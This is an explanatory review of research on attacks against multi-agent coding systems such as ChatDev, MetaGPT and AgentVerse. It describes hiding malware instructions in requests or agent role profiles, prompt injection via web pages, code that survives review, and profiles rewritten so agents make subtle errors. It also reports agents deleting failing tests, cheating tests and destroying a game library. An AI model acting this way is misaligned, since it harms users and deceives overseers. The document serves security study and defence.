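# Malicious Agents and Foundation-Model Bias in Multi-Agent Software Systems

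## How a team of agents writes software, and where harm can enter

A multi-agent software system is a group of AI agents that divide the work of writing a program, much as the staff of a software company do. One agent drafts the requirements, another designs the program, and others write, review and test the code. Researchers have studied two threats to such systems. First, an agent inside the team can do harm, either because somebody has exploited it or because of how it goes about its task, and the user then receives a program that does things they didn't ask for. Second, the agents can carry biases from their underlying AI models into the code without anyone intending it.

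Every agent runs on a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can serve as the base for many agents and products. The model becomes an agent when someone gives it a role, instructions, a memory and tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The role profile contains the standing instructions for the agent's role, such as programmer or tester. Tools are programs the agent can call, such as a web search or a code interpreter. Memory is the record of earlier work that the system gives the model on each of the agent's turns. A multi-agent pipeline is a group of agents that pass work to one another to produce software, and the orchestrator is the agent or program that decides which of them acts next.

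Most figures for how much production code agents write come from companies that also sell the agents. Anthropic claims in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google says the share was 75% in 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review the code. Jon Keegan of Sherwood News quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on engineers "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". Neither company's figure separates code written by a team of agents from code that one engineer produced with one agent.

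### One request, from requirement to release

*Shadows in the Code* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a request to build a BMI calculator as its example of an innocent request, and the example below starts from the same one. Body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, so the program needs two inputs, one formula and a screen. The roles and handovers come from MetaGPT, a system modelled on the working procedures of a software company (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), and the review step comes from ChatDev (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The details of the calculator are invented.

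The Product Manager agent acts first. It reads the user's one-line request, may search the web for similar products, and writes a requirements document with goals, user stories, a review of competing products and a list of requirements. In doing so, it decides many things the user left open, such as whether the calculator should accept feet and pounds, ask for age or sex, or keep a history. Qian and colleagues noticed that agents often add functions nobody specified, and considered this a benefit.

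The Architect agent reads the requirements document and writes a design that lists the files, the data structures and the interfaces between the parts, with a diagram of which part calls which. The Project Manager agent breaks the design into tasks, one for each code file. Each task goes to an Engineer agent, which uses the requirements and the design to write the code, then runs it and fixes it when there are errors, with up to three retries in MetaGPT.

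During review, a reviewer agent reads the code without running it and sends comments to the programmer agent, which revises the code and sends it back. In ChatDev, this repeats until two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or for at most ten rounds. In Qian and colleagues' runs, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the programmer had named a function but never implemented it, which accounted for about 35% of the discussions.

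The code is then tested. MetaGPT's QA Engineer agent reads it and writes test cases. For a BMI calculator, a test might enter 70 kg and 1.75 m and expect 22.9. ChatDev's tester runs the whole program and passes the error messages back to the programmer. Neither arrangement guarantees much by itself. In the sample run printed in the MetaGPT paper, the line of the test file that imports the code under test is commented out, so the tests could not have run as printed.

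The two research systems stop here and give the user a folder of files. A company adds a check before release. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged into the codebase, and engineers direct and review the work. After release, members of the public enter their weight and height into the calculator.

### Fixed casts, recruited casts and the lines between agents

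ChatDev and MetaGPT both follow the waterfall model, a fixed sequence of phases. ChatDev splits each phase into subtasks, and two agents complete each subtask through conversation. An instructor gives directions and an assistant carries them out. *Think-on-Process* (2024), which uses ChatDev as its engine, lists seven roles: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. The chief executive and the chief technology officer work out the design together. When an instruction is too vague, the assistant asks for details, such as the exact name of a library, before it answers. The two agents keep their conversation in memory within a phase, but ChatDev passes only the solutions to the next phase. The tester of the BMI calculator therefore gets the code without the discussion in which agents decided to round the result.

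MetaGPT replaces most of the conversation with documents, because Hong and colleagues feared that free conversation would distort information as it passed from agent to agent. The agents publish their documents in a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the ones relevant to its role and starts work once it has received everything it depends on.

Each team reported that its own system performed better. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's, while Hong and colleagues scored MetaGPT at 3.9 out of 4 for executability and ChatDev at 2.1. These results are weak evidence of which system is better, because the tasks and scales differ and both teams used models from 2023. Qian and colleagues thought ChatDev was better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications.

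*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) assembles a team for each task instead of using a fixed one. A recruiter agent reads the task and describes the experts needed, and each description becomes the role profile of a new agent. The experts discuss what to do and carry it out. An evaluator, either a person or another agent, then compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the evaluator sends feedback to the recruiter, which can change the team for the next round. For software, Chen and colleagues prefer a team in which one agent proposes a solution and the others criticise it until they agree or reach the limit on rounds.

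Their demonstration, a desktop calculator in Python, is similar to the BMI example. A single agent produced only the basic functions, while the group's version also had keyboard input, colours to tell the buttons apart and better error handling. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the group raised GPT-4's score modestly, from 83.5% to 89.0%.

A second way to describe a team is by who sends messages to whom. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, borrow three structures from management science:

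| Structure | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One-way messages along a chain: A → B → C | MetaGPT |
| Flat | Mutual exchange only: A ↔ B ↔ C | Camel, in which a "user" agent keeps refining an "assistant" agent's output |
| Hierarchical | One-way direction from above, mutual exchange below: A → (B ↔ C) | AgentVerse |

Huang and colleagues also formally define a hierarchy as a tree without cycles. Read strictly, that definition rules out the exchange between B and C, so the looser version in the table is the one to use. ChatDev is not among the six systems they tested, and it fits none of the table's rows neatly because its phases form a chain but two agents talk back and forth within each phase. A team's structure affects how far one agent's mistake spreads, and in their tests the hierarchical teams lost the least performance.

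Agents pass each other both work and messages about the work. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls the work data, and calls status reports, error messages and progress updates metadata. For the BMI calculator, the file with the formula is data, and a note that one test out of four has failed is metadata. An orchestrator uses metadata to choose the next agent. If an agent reports that it cannot open a file, the orchestrator may pass the job to an agent with more powerful tools. Even a pipeline that inspects every line of code may accept that report without checking it.

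Status reports have less influence in ChatDev and MetaGPT, where they mostly determine whether the agents repeat a step or move on. In AgentVerse, the evaluator's feedback can change who is on the team. A fixed order does not by itself make a system safe, since Triedman and colleagues' attacks also succeeded against agents that took turns in a preset order.

### Six points of entry

On the BMI calculator, harm can enter in six places.

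1. The user. The order can be for a calculator that secretly sends off whatever people type into it. The agents are then in good order and the user is the attacker. How far such an order travels depends on the system. According to Wang and colleagues, MetaGPT gives the user's request only to the first agent, while ChatDev and AgentVerse pass it to all of them, and they suspect this is why MetaGPT gave in to malicious users less often.

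2. A role profile. Here the user is innocent, and the programmer agent arrives with harmful instructions in its profile. Both Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues imagine a market in which specialised companies supply expert agents and somebody else assembles them, with no central control over what is inside. Profiles have a strong effect on the code. When Qian and colleagues removed the roles from ChatDev's agents, the overall quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, more than for any other part they took out.

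3. A message between agents. Every profile can be clean while someone alters the design document on its way to the Engineer, say by changing the unit for height. A wrong message can also do damage without an attacker. Chen and colleagues traced roughly a tenth of the errors on a mathematics benchmark to agents on GPT-3.5 that began with the right answer and gave it up after wrong feedback from a teammate. They did not see this with GPT-4.

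4. Outside content. The Product Manager looks up rival calculators and reads a web page that contains hidden instructions, which the agent then follows. This is prompt injection. Triedman and colleagues assume that all the agents are benign and that the attacker controls nothing except a page or a file that the system will read.

5. The model itself. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model, meaning behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A model can also simply have bad habits. Either way the flaw may sit in several agents at once: in the experiments of Qian and colleagues, every agent ran on GPT-3.5, the reviewer included.

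6. An agent's own pursuit of its task. Suppose the Engineer has to make the tests pass, fails twice, and deletes the test. Nobody attacked anything. Chen and colleagues saw a cruder version in the video game Minecraft, where agents with orders to craft objects occasionally harmed other agents, or destroyed a village library, to get materials they could have gathered.

Papers use several overlapping terms for the agent at fault. A malicious agent works towards a harmful end, such as a programmer agent that its supplier built to leak users' body weights. An agent is compromised if an attacker has altered its instructions, messages, inputs or model. A Product Manager agent that passes on instructions from a poisoned web page is compromised, even though its own profile contains no harmful goal. A faulty agent introduces errors, whether or not anyone intends them. A programmer agent is merely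 faulty if it forgets to convert centimetres into metres, so that its calculator gives a BMI of 0.0023 for someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall.

Huang and colleagues call both clumsy and malicious agents "faulty". This is reasonable for their purpose, because they measure how much the team's work deteriorates, and a wrong formula does the same damage whether it was accidental or deliberate. Wang and colleagues' "malicious agents" are compromised agents in the sense above, because the experimenters added harmful instructions to ordinary role profiles.

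Inherited bias can enter without an attacker or a broken agent. Even with an innocent request, clean profiles and no trap in any web page, the finished calculator might recommend a diet to women and weight training to men with the same BMI. Gender is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that should not affect a given decision, and nothing in the request gave a reason to use it. In this example, the programmer agent has reproduced an association from the model's training data. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif, 2026) points out that developers disclose little about such data and that bias can spread from it into later tasks. Technical preferences can enter the same way, such as a library that the model favours whether or not it suits the job.

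A security team searching this pipeline for an intruder will find no altered profile or injected instruction. The reviewer agent may not flag the two recommendations either, because if it runs on the same model as the programmer, it may well carry the same association.

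## Malicious instructions from a user or in an agent's role profile

An attacker can use plain text to get a team of agents to write malware. A malicious user can put the text in the request, and an attacker who supplied one of the agents can put it in that agent's role profile. Wang and colleagues tried both attacks on ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, using the same software tasks and the same malicious text. Of the three systems, MetaGPT was the most resistant to the malicious user and the least resistant to the compromised agents.

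### The same text in two places

Wang and colleagues call the first scenario "malicious user, benign agents". The user's request includes a secret instruction, for instance to email out whatever people type into a BMI calculator. The main worry is that a person who cannot program might get working malware just by describing it.

In the second scenario, "benign user, malicious agents", the secret instruction is in the profile of one or more agents, where the user never sees it.

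The paper's notation shows how little separates the two. Let $A$ be the team of agents, $P_b$ the harmless request, $P_m$ the malicious text and $S$ the finished software, and let ⊕ mean that one text is added to another. With a malicious user,

$S = A(P_b \oplus P_m)$

With compromised agents, each affected agent $a_i$ becomes $a_i' = a_i \oplus P_m$, and the altered team $A'$ receives a clean request:

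$S = A'(P_b)$

The malicious text consists of a short summary of the secret task, a longer description of how it should work, and some code. Wang and colleagues named the method IMBIA, for Implicit Malicious Behavior Injection Attack.

Users who can supply the right line of code already have some skill, so the code doesn't fit well with the worry about unskilled users. But the attack mostly worked without it. When Wang and colleagues gave the agents only the summary, without the description or code, success fell by 33 percentage points with a malicious user and by 17 points with compromised agents, and still exceeded 54%. These figures are consistent with the ChatDev results, where the drops would leave success rates of about 60% and 54%. The description had contributed more to the attack's success than the code.

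### 480 orders and an AI judge

The harmless requests come from a set of 1,200 software descriptions that the ChatDev team compiled in 40 subcategories. Wang and colleagues drew one description at random from each subcategory and combined it with each of twelve malicious behaviours, for a total of 480 cases. Three behaviours are typical of trojans, such as sending the user's inputs to an attacker, and three of spyware, such as taking screenshots. Three push advertising at the user, two hold files or the screen to ransom, and one copies code into other files, as a virus does. For the main comparison, all three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

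AgentVerse is a general framework, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt it. They started from its Python calculator demonstration, made it save the code to files, and changed the criteria for running another round.

An attack counted as a success if the finished program could carry out the malicious behaviour. To judge this, a larger model, GPT-4o, read the code and graded it from 0 to 3. Level 0 means the program contains no malicious code. Level 1 means it contains malicious code that would not work, for example because nothing calls the harmful function. At level 2 the behaviour works but is limited or visible to the user, and at level 3 it works fully and covertly. Success presumably means level 2 or 3. A separate rejection rate counts the cases in which the agents refused or delivered a program without malicious code, so a program whose malicious code doesn't work is neither a success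 nor a rejection.

Human evaluators checked the judge on 407 programs and agreed with it in 86% of cases on average. Agreement ranged from 76% for programs that force the user onto advertising sites to 97% for programs that display advertisements. All 407 came from ChatDev with a malicious user. They were generated with GPT-3.5 because GPT-4o-mini produced too few failed attacks to test the judge on. Wang and colleagues report no such check for MetaGPT, AgentVerse or the compromised agents.

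Another problem is that the judge's instructions define level 0, but no step in their procedure leads to it. The judge picks the most likely of the twelve behaviours, checks for level 1, and otherwise chooses between levels 2 and 3. A judge that followed these steps exactly would give even a harmless program at least level 1, and the rejection rate would be too low.

### Why MetaGPT resists one attack and fails against the other

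The malicious user succeeded in 93% of cases on ChatDev, 71% on AgentVerse and 45% on MetaGPT. Compromised agents succeeded in 71% of cases on ChatDev, 45% on AgentVerse and 84% on MetaGPT. The figures for compromised agents are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried seven combinations of agents on each system and reported the most effective one, whereas the malicious user had only one point of entry.

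The programs were about as good as those produced without an attack. Their code matched the harmless request about as closely, so a user who tried the BMI calculator would find that it calculated BMI.

Wang and colleagues suspect that MetaGPT did better against malicious users because only its Product Manager sees the request. A malicious instruction hidden in that request reaches the code only if it remains in the requirements, then the design, then the task list. This may also explain why the protection disappears when the instruction is in the Engineer's profile, since the Engineer writes the code and receives the instruction directly.

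AgentVerse did best against compromised agents. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its group discussions, in which no single agent controls a whole phase. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, which follow fixed sequences, a single agent does. Both explanations are plausible, but no experiment has tested either one separately. An obvious test would be to change MetaGPT so that every agent sees the request, and then repeat the attack.

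*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, supports the ranking for compromised agents. It tested attacks on six multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and AgentVerse, with one malicious agent at a time. On programming tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attempts to make the system do something the user had not asked for succeeded in 100% of cases on MetaGPT and 48% on AgentVerse. These figures combine attacks through role profiles, inputs and messages. In the paper's separate defence experiment, the success rate on MetaGPT was 79% before any defence was added, but the gap between the two systems is wide in both experiments.

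The gap closes when the attacker wants agents to give away confidential information. An and colleagues measured an 80% success rate for this attack on both systems. AgentVerse's discussions may stop a stray instruction from taking over the task, but they did not prevent these leaks. ChatDev was not among the six systems tested.

Limiting which agents see a malicious user's request appears to protect MetaGPT in one study but to make teams more likely to carry it out in another, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026). In the second study, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues gave harmful programming requests to teams with design, coding, review and testing roles. With GPT-4o, the teams completed the harmful task in 42.5% of cases when the agents worked in a chain, 20.6% when they all communicated with one another, and 17.5% when a central orchestrator passed on the messages. Each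 agent in the chain sees only what the previous one produced, and the agents refused at the planning stage in 8% of cases.

The two results may be compatible, because the requests differ. In Wang and colleagues' cases, the harmful part is added to an ordinary program and can be lost at any handover. Hagag and colleagues used requests that were harmful as a whole, such as a program to flood a network with traffic. Because the harmful part is the task itself, it remains after a handover, but the signs of what the program is for can be lost. Hagag and colleagues say they lack a coherent theory of why architecture has the effects it does. In their browser tests, the orchestrator arrangement was the riskiest of the three.

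### Which agents to compromise

Wang and colleagues grouped the agents by phase to find out where a compromised agent does the most harm. They put the malicious text into the profiles for one phase at a time (design, coding or testing), then for each pair of phases, then for all three.

Compromising the testing agents was the most effective attack on ChatDev, while attacks on the design agents had almost no effect. The testing result is less surprising given that ChatDev's programmer also takes part in the testing phase, where it repairs whatever the tester has found. Wang and colleagues treated the programmer in coding and the programmer in testing as separate targets, so a compromised "testing phase" includes an agent that edits the code after the reviewer has finished.

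In both MetaGPT and AgentVerse, coding was the most damaging single phase to attack. In MetaGPT, this meant attacking one agent, the Engineer. Attacking design did the least damage in MetaGPT, while attacks on design and testing were about equally damaging in AgentVerse.

In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) left the agents' profiles unchanged and inserted a data-stealing function into the code after the coder agent had written it. Their results help explain why clean agents downstream don't always remove malicious code. With GPT-4.1-mini and only a tester downstream, the function survived in 92% of cases if the attacker inserted it once, and in all cases if the attacker reinserted it after every revision. A tester checks whether the program does what it should, and has little reason to notice that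 it also does something else. Adding a reviewer cut these figures to 1% and 7%, even though the reviewer hadn't been told to look for security problems.

The quality of the reviewer's model made a large difference. With two small open models, Mistral 7B and Code Llama 7B, the malicious function survived review about 95% of the time under the repeated attack. The tasks also made the malicious code easy to spot, because each was a single short function from HumanEval, where code that reads a password file stands out. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that such code would be easier to hide in a project with many files.

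Compromising every agent was not the most effective attack on any of the three systems, and on ChatDev even compromising the coding and testing agents together worked less well than compromising the testing agents alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful code from earlier phases builds up in the testing agents' memory until it triggers the model's safety training. They also suggest that agents given both the user's task and a secret one waver between the two, and that more such agents produce more wavering. The published results show the drop in success but not its cause. Simpler explanations would also fit. For example, two agents that each try to add the same hidden function could break it.

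The result is still unwelcome for anyone who checks agents from outside suppliers, because an attacker doesn't need to control the team. One agent in the right place did at least as much damage as several.

### Do stronger models write more malware?

Wang and colleagues also ran ChatDev on twelve other foundation models, with the malicious user only. They concluded that more advanced models are in most cases more vulnerable. The first two columns of figures below show their results, and the third shows the remaining cases, which were neither successes nor rejections.

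| Foundation model | Attack succeeded | Rejected | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| o3 | 81.1% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.8% | 5.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 5.2% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
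| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.2% | 7.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.9% | 4.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 9.6% | 48.1% |

The claim holds within most families. Success rises with size across the three Llama models, from Gemini Flash to Gemini Pro, and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its successor. The top of the table fits the claim less well. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranks above GPT-4 Turbo and o3, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ranks below V3. The judge disagrees with people one time in seven, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence either way.

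The last column explains the results better than the claim does. In the Llama family, success rises from 42% to 78%, but rejections barely change (10% for the smallest model, 7% for the middle one and 12% for the largest). The remainder falls from 48% to 10%. The smallest Llama accepted the malicious order about as readily as the others but then, it seems, failed to build working malware in nearly half the cases. GPT-3.5 looks similar. If the 407 programs in the human check were all that ran out of its 480, then about 73 did not run.

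The table therefore mostly measures competence. Nearly all the models went along with the order nearly all the time, and the better programmers among them managed to carry it out. It would be wrong to call the smallest Llama the safest model here, because it failed for lack of skill, not because it refused.

The paper's quality scores fit this reading only loosely. DeepSeek-R1's programs scored lower overall than the smallest Llama's (0.34 against 0.45), yet its malware worked far more often. The gap in the judge's instructions also adds some doubt, because the last column may include a few harmless programs.

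An and colleagues found the same effect in CAMEL, the user-and-assistant pair. It had the lowest rate of hijacked programming tasks in their tests, at 20%, but it also solved only 14% of the programming tasks when nobody attacked it, and they attributed its apparent safety to that weakness. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a survey of malicious-code tests, describes a similar result from RedCode, a benchmark for single code agents, on which more capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more effective harmful software.

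GPT-4o-mini was the most vulnerable of the thirteen models Wang and colleagues tested, but the least vulnerable of the three An and colleagues tested, which also included GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. The two studies used different attacks and systems, so a model's rank in one study is a poor guide to its rank in another.

Refusal rates also generalize poorly from one benchmark to another. According to the same survey, eleven models tested on RMCBench refused 40% of malicious requests written in words and 12% of those that started from existing code. On RedCode, by contrast, models rejected requests in words less often than requests in code. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) argues that such rates are not comparable at present, because the test sets mix different things, such as requests to write a keylogger and requests to explain one. Wang and colleagues' rejection rate also mixes different outcomes,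 since it counts harmless programs along with refusals.

The newest models in the table date from 2025. The best evidence on a later model comes from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, by Hagag and colleagues, which covers only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the harmful programming tasks. Agent teams running on GPT-5.4 completed none of those tasks in any arrangement.

That zero is encouraging, but it covers only openly harmful requests, and a model can respond very differently when the harm is hidden. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of the harmful tasks in Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, however they divided the roles. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which hid the harm behind an ordinary request, it built working malware in 88% of cases. The comparison is rough because browsing and programming are different jobs, but it is reason enough not to assume that GPT-5.4 would also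 refuse the hidden orders. Neither Hagag and colleagues nor An and colleagues reran the 480 cases on a newer model.

### A warning in the prompt as a defence

Wang and colleagues' defence, Adv-IMBIA, is also plain text. It lists things the software must not do, such as sending private information anywhere, opening web addresses unrelated to the task, or copying itself. It tells the agents not to write such code, and to delete it or stop work if they find any.

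The warning goes into the agents' profiles when the user is malicious and into the user's request when the agents are compromised, so it is always in the part the attacker doesn't control. In the earlier notation, with $P_{adv}$ for the warning and $A^*$ for a team whose profiles contain it, the two cases are $S = A^*(P_b \oplus P_m)$ and $S = A'(P_b \oplus P_{adv})$.

Wang and colleagues report that the defence reduced the malicious user's success by 73% on ChatDev, 40% on MetaGPT and 49% on AgentVerse. With compromised agents the reductions were 45%, 7% and 42%. These have to be percentage points. On ChatDev, rejections started at 1.7% and supposedly rose by 72%. As a relative increase, that would bring them to about 3% while attack success fell to 25%, and most of the 480 cases would have ended as broken malware. Read as points, rejections rise to about 74% and successes fall to about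 20%, which is a believable total. The attack success rates then change as follows, with the second figure in each cell worked out from the rounded results:

| System | Malicious user | Compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% → 20% | 71% → 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% → 5% | 84% → 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% → 22% | 45% → 3% |

On AgentVerse with compromised agents, the warning raised rejections by 62 points and lowered successes by 42. The other 20 points must have come from attempts that would have produced broken malware without the warning.

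The exception is MetaGPT with compromised agents, where the warning had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues conclude in general terms that it is harder to defend from the user's side. MetaGPT's structure suggests a more specific reason. The warning is sent with the request, which goes only to the Product Manager, so the compromised Engineer may never read it, just as a malicious user's instructions did not reach the Engineer.

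Protecting a few agents was enough against a malicious user. Wang and colleagues tried the warning in the same seven combinations of phases, and the table shows the results for the best combination on each system. On MetaGPT, protecting the design agents worked best, which makes sense if the request enters there. On ChatDev, protecting the coding and testing agents together worked best, and the testing agents mattered most. AgentVerse did best with every agent protected, but protecting only coding and testing came close, and the coding agents gave the most protection of any single phase. A company with limited time could start with the agents that mattered most on the system it runs, since no single phase was the best choice for all three.

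It is harder to say how well the warning would work outside these tests. Its prohibitions closely match the twelve malicious behaviours, so the agents in effect had a list of the attacks in advance. Wang and colleagues did not test a behaviour missing from that list, or an attacker who knows about the warning and words instructions to avoid it. An and colleagues' results with another defence of this type, which repeats the user's task to the agents, are a reason for caution. On MetaGPT, that defence cut hijacking from 79% to 10%, but attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 72% of the time with it and 60% without it.

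The published measurements also do not include the quality of ordinary software built under the defence. The warning allows a program to process user input only on the user's own machine and forbids sending it out by any channel. A BMI calculator can work under that rule, but an email program or an online booking form has to send out what users type. Agents that took the warning literally would therefore have to refuse an honest customer who asked for one.

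## One bad agent among good ones

Wang and colleagues' attackers had a specific aim, such as stealing users' data. An agent without such an aim can also damage the team's work by doing its own part badly. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of one such agent on a team. On programming tasks, performance fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, which left the teams solving fewer problems than a single honest agent working alone.

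### Two ways to spoil an agent

Huang and colleagues wanted faulty agents for any system and any task, so they automated the sabotage in two ways.

AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role profile. The model identifies the agent's job from the profile, lists ways of doing it wrong that teammates would be unlikely to notice, and writes them into the profile. The agent still appears to do its usual work.

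AutoInject alters the agent's messages on their way to the next agent, without changing the agent itself. A language model replaces some of the lines with faulty ones. The experimenter sets $P_m$, the probability that AutoInject alters a message, and $P_e$, the share of lines it replaces in that message. In the main experiments $P_m = 1$ and $P_e = 0.2$, so every message from the affected agent arrived with a fifth of its lines wrong.

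The experimenter also chooses the type of error. A syntactic error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the rules of the programming language. A semantic error leaves code that looks normal but gives the wrong answer, for example because a loop starts at 1 instead of 0. The main experiments used semantic errors. When Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of them, the largest groups were wrong indexes or boundaries (23), wrong calculations (20) and faulty logic (12).

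A rewritten profile gives much less control over how many errors the agent makes. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines, the agents averaged 1.6%. When asked for 40%, they averaged 9.5%, and individual results ranged from 0% to 90%.

### What one faulty agent costs

The six systems cover the linear, flat and hierarchical structures. The linear systems are MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, which has an analyst, a coder and a tester. Camel and SPP are flat, and in SPP one model plays two to five characters. AgentVerse and MAD are hierarchical, and in MAD two debaters argue in front of a judge. In each system, Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty and didn't warn the others. They chose an agent that does the work itself, such as the coder, rather than one that hands out tasks.

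The teams wrote code for the 164 HumanEval problems, answered 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences, and tried to pick the chatbot answer that human judges had preferred in each of 80 pairs. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming.

All scores run from 0 to 100. Across the tasks, both kinds of sabotage and two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), the hierarchical teams lost an average of 5.5 points, the flat teams 10.5 and the linear teams 23.7. The losses by task were 22.6 points for code, 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for comparing answers and 4.7 for translation.

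Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how exact the work has to be. A single small error can break a program but rarely ruins a translation. The scoring probably contributes too, because HumanEval marks each program as right or wrong, whereas the translation score varies by degree and may miss some damage. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the profile of a single GPT-3.5 agent to make it translate badly, its translation score stayed at exactly 68.42.

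Good teammates repaired much of the damage. A single GPT-3.5 agent with a sabotaged profile solved 4% of the programming problems, down from 58%. Teams with one such agent still solved 45%. But teams without a faulty agent solved 65%, so one bad member lowered the score by more than teamwork had raised it.

A better model didn't make the teams safer. Teams lost 21 to 24 points on code with GPT-4o and 20 to 26 with GPT-3.5. Across all the tasks, AutoTransform did more harm with GPT-4o (18 points) than with GPT-3.5 (11). Huang and colleagues think GPT-4o was better at following the instruction to make subtle mistakes, while GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of it and fix their errors when teammates asked. Skill similarly helped the models in Wang and colleagues' tests build working malware.

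In a small demonstration, Huang and colleagues asked Camel to build the game Snake, and it produced a playable version. When they sabotaged the coding agent's profile, the game still started, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed and the left arrow key could send it upwards. With AutoInject, the game didn't run.

### A boss or a second opinion?

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams based on these results. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because the teams also differ in how many agents answer the same question. In both linear systems, the faulty agent was the only coder, so it wrote the whole program. In MAD, it was one of two debaters who each wrote and defended a solution, and the judge could choose the other debater's solution.

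The results for individual systems make this a serious possibility. They cover programming only, with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject:

| System | Structure | Faulty agent | No errors | With errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | Engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
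| MAD | Hierarchical | One of two debaters | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

AgentVerse has a hierarchy, but in the arrangement its developers prefer for software, one agent proposes the solution and the others criticise it. It lost 23.2 points, the same as MetaGPT. Most of the hierarchical advantage on code therefore came from MAD, which had a second solution to fall back on. The linear teams also did no worse than the flat ones here, losing an average of 29 points compared with 32.

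Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation. They credit a higher-level agent, such as MAD's judge, that receives several versions of the answer from agents doing the same job. A judge that received only one version would lack this advantage.

Supervision may still explain part of the gap. AgentVerse started from a higher score than MetaGPT, so the same loss left it with 68% of its original score, compared with MetaGPT's 54%. Their scores also diverged when the share of wrong lines rose from 20% to 60%, with AgentVerse still solving 38% of the problems and MetaGPT only 7%.

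Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, and the hierarchical teams again lost the least. With Llama 3.1 70B and AutoTransform, they lost 9 points, compared with 38 for the flat teams and 62 for the linear ones. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT models, but these results can't show which of the two explanations is right, because changing the model doesn't change how many agents write a solution.

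They also built two new teams of four for the arithmetic questions. In one, a leader coordinated three workers, and in the other, all four members exchanged answers with each other. The team with a leader fell from 36% to 30% under AutoTransform and 28% under AutoInject. The team without one fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. There were only 50 questions, so the team without a leader lost just one more correct answer than the other team under AutoTransform and two more under AutoInject, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

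Another weakness of the 23.7-point figure for linear teams is that MetaGPT was the only linear system tested outside programming. MetaGPT simulates a software company, so Huang and colleagues had to write new prompts for it to translate Chinese. They acknowledge that differences in prompts and roles may explain some of the gaps between structures.

Results on a newer model are mixed. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) tested MetaGPT and AgentVerse on GPT-4.1-mini by randomly replacing, deleting or shuffling words in either the agents' prompts or their outputs. The systems had to build web applications and programs with a graphical interface. On the graphical programs, AgentVerse lost 22 points and MetaGPT 49 when prompts were damaged, and 29 and 48 when outputs were damaged. On the web applications, AgentVerse lost slightly less than MetaGPT when prompts were damaged but more when outputs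 were damaged (40 points against 30).

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence for the value of a second solution. It studies agents that cheat on tests by submitting code that passes without solving the problem. In one experiment, a cheating agent and three clean agents worked separately on the same problem. A fifth agent, also clean, looked at the four solutions and their test results and wrote the final version. When at least one clean solution had passed the tests, cheating code almost never reached the final version. When none had, cheating code reached the final version with several of the models. Problems that a clean agent can solve are presumably also easier for the fifth agent, so the presence of a clean solution may not fully explain the difference.

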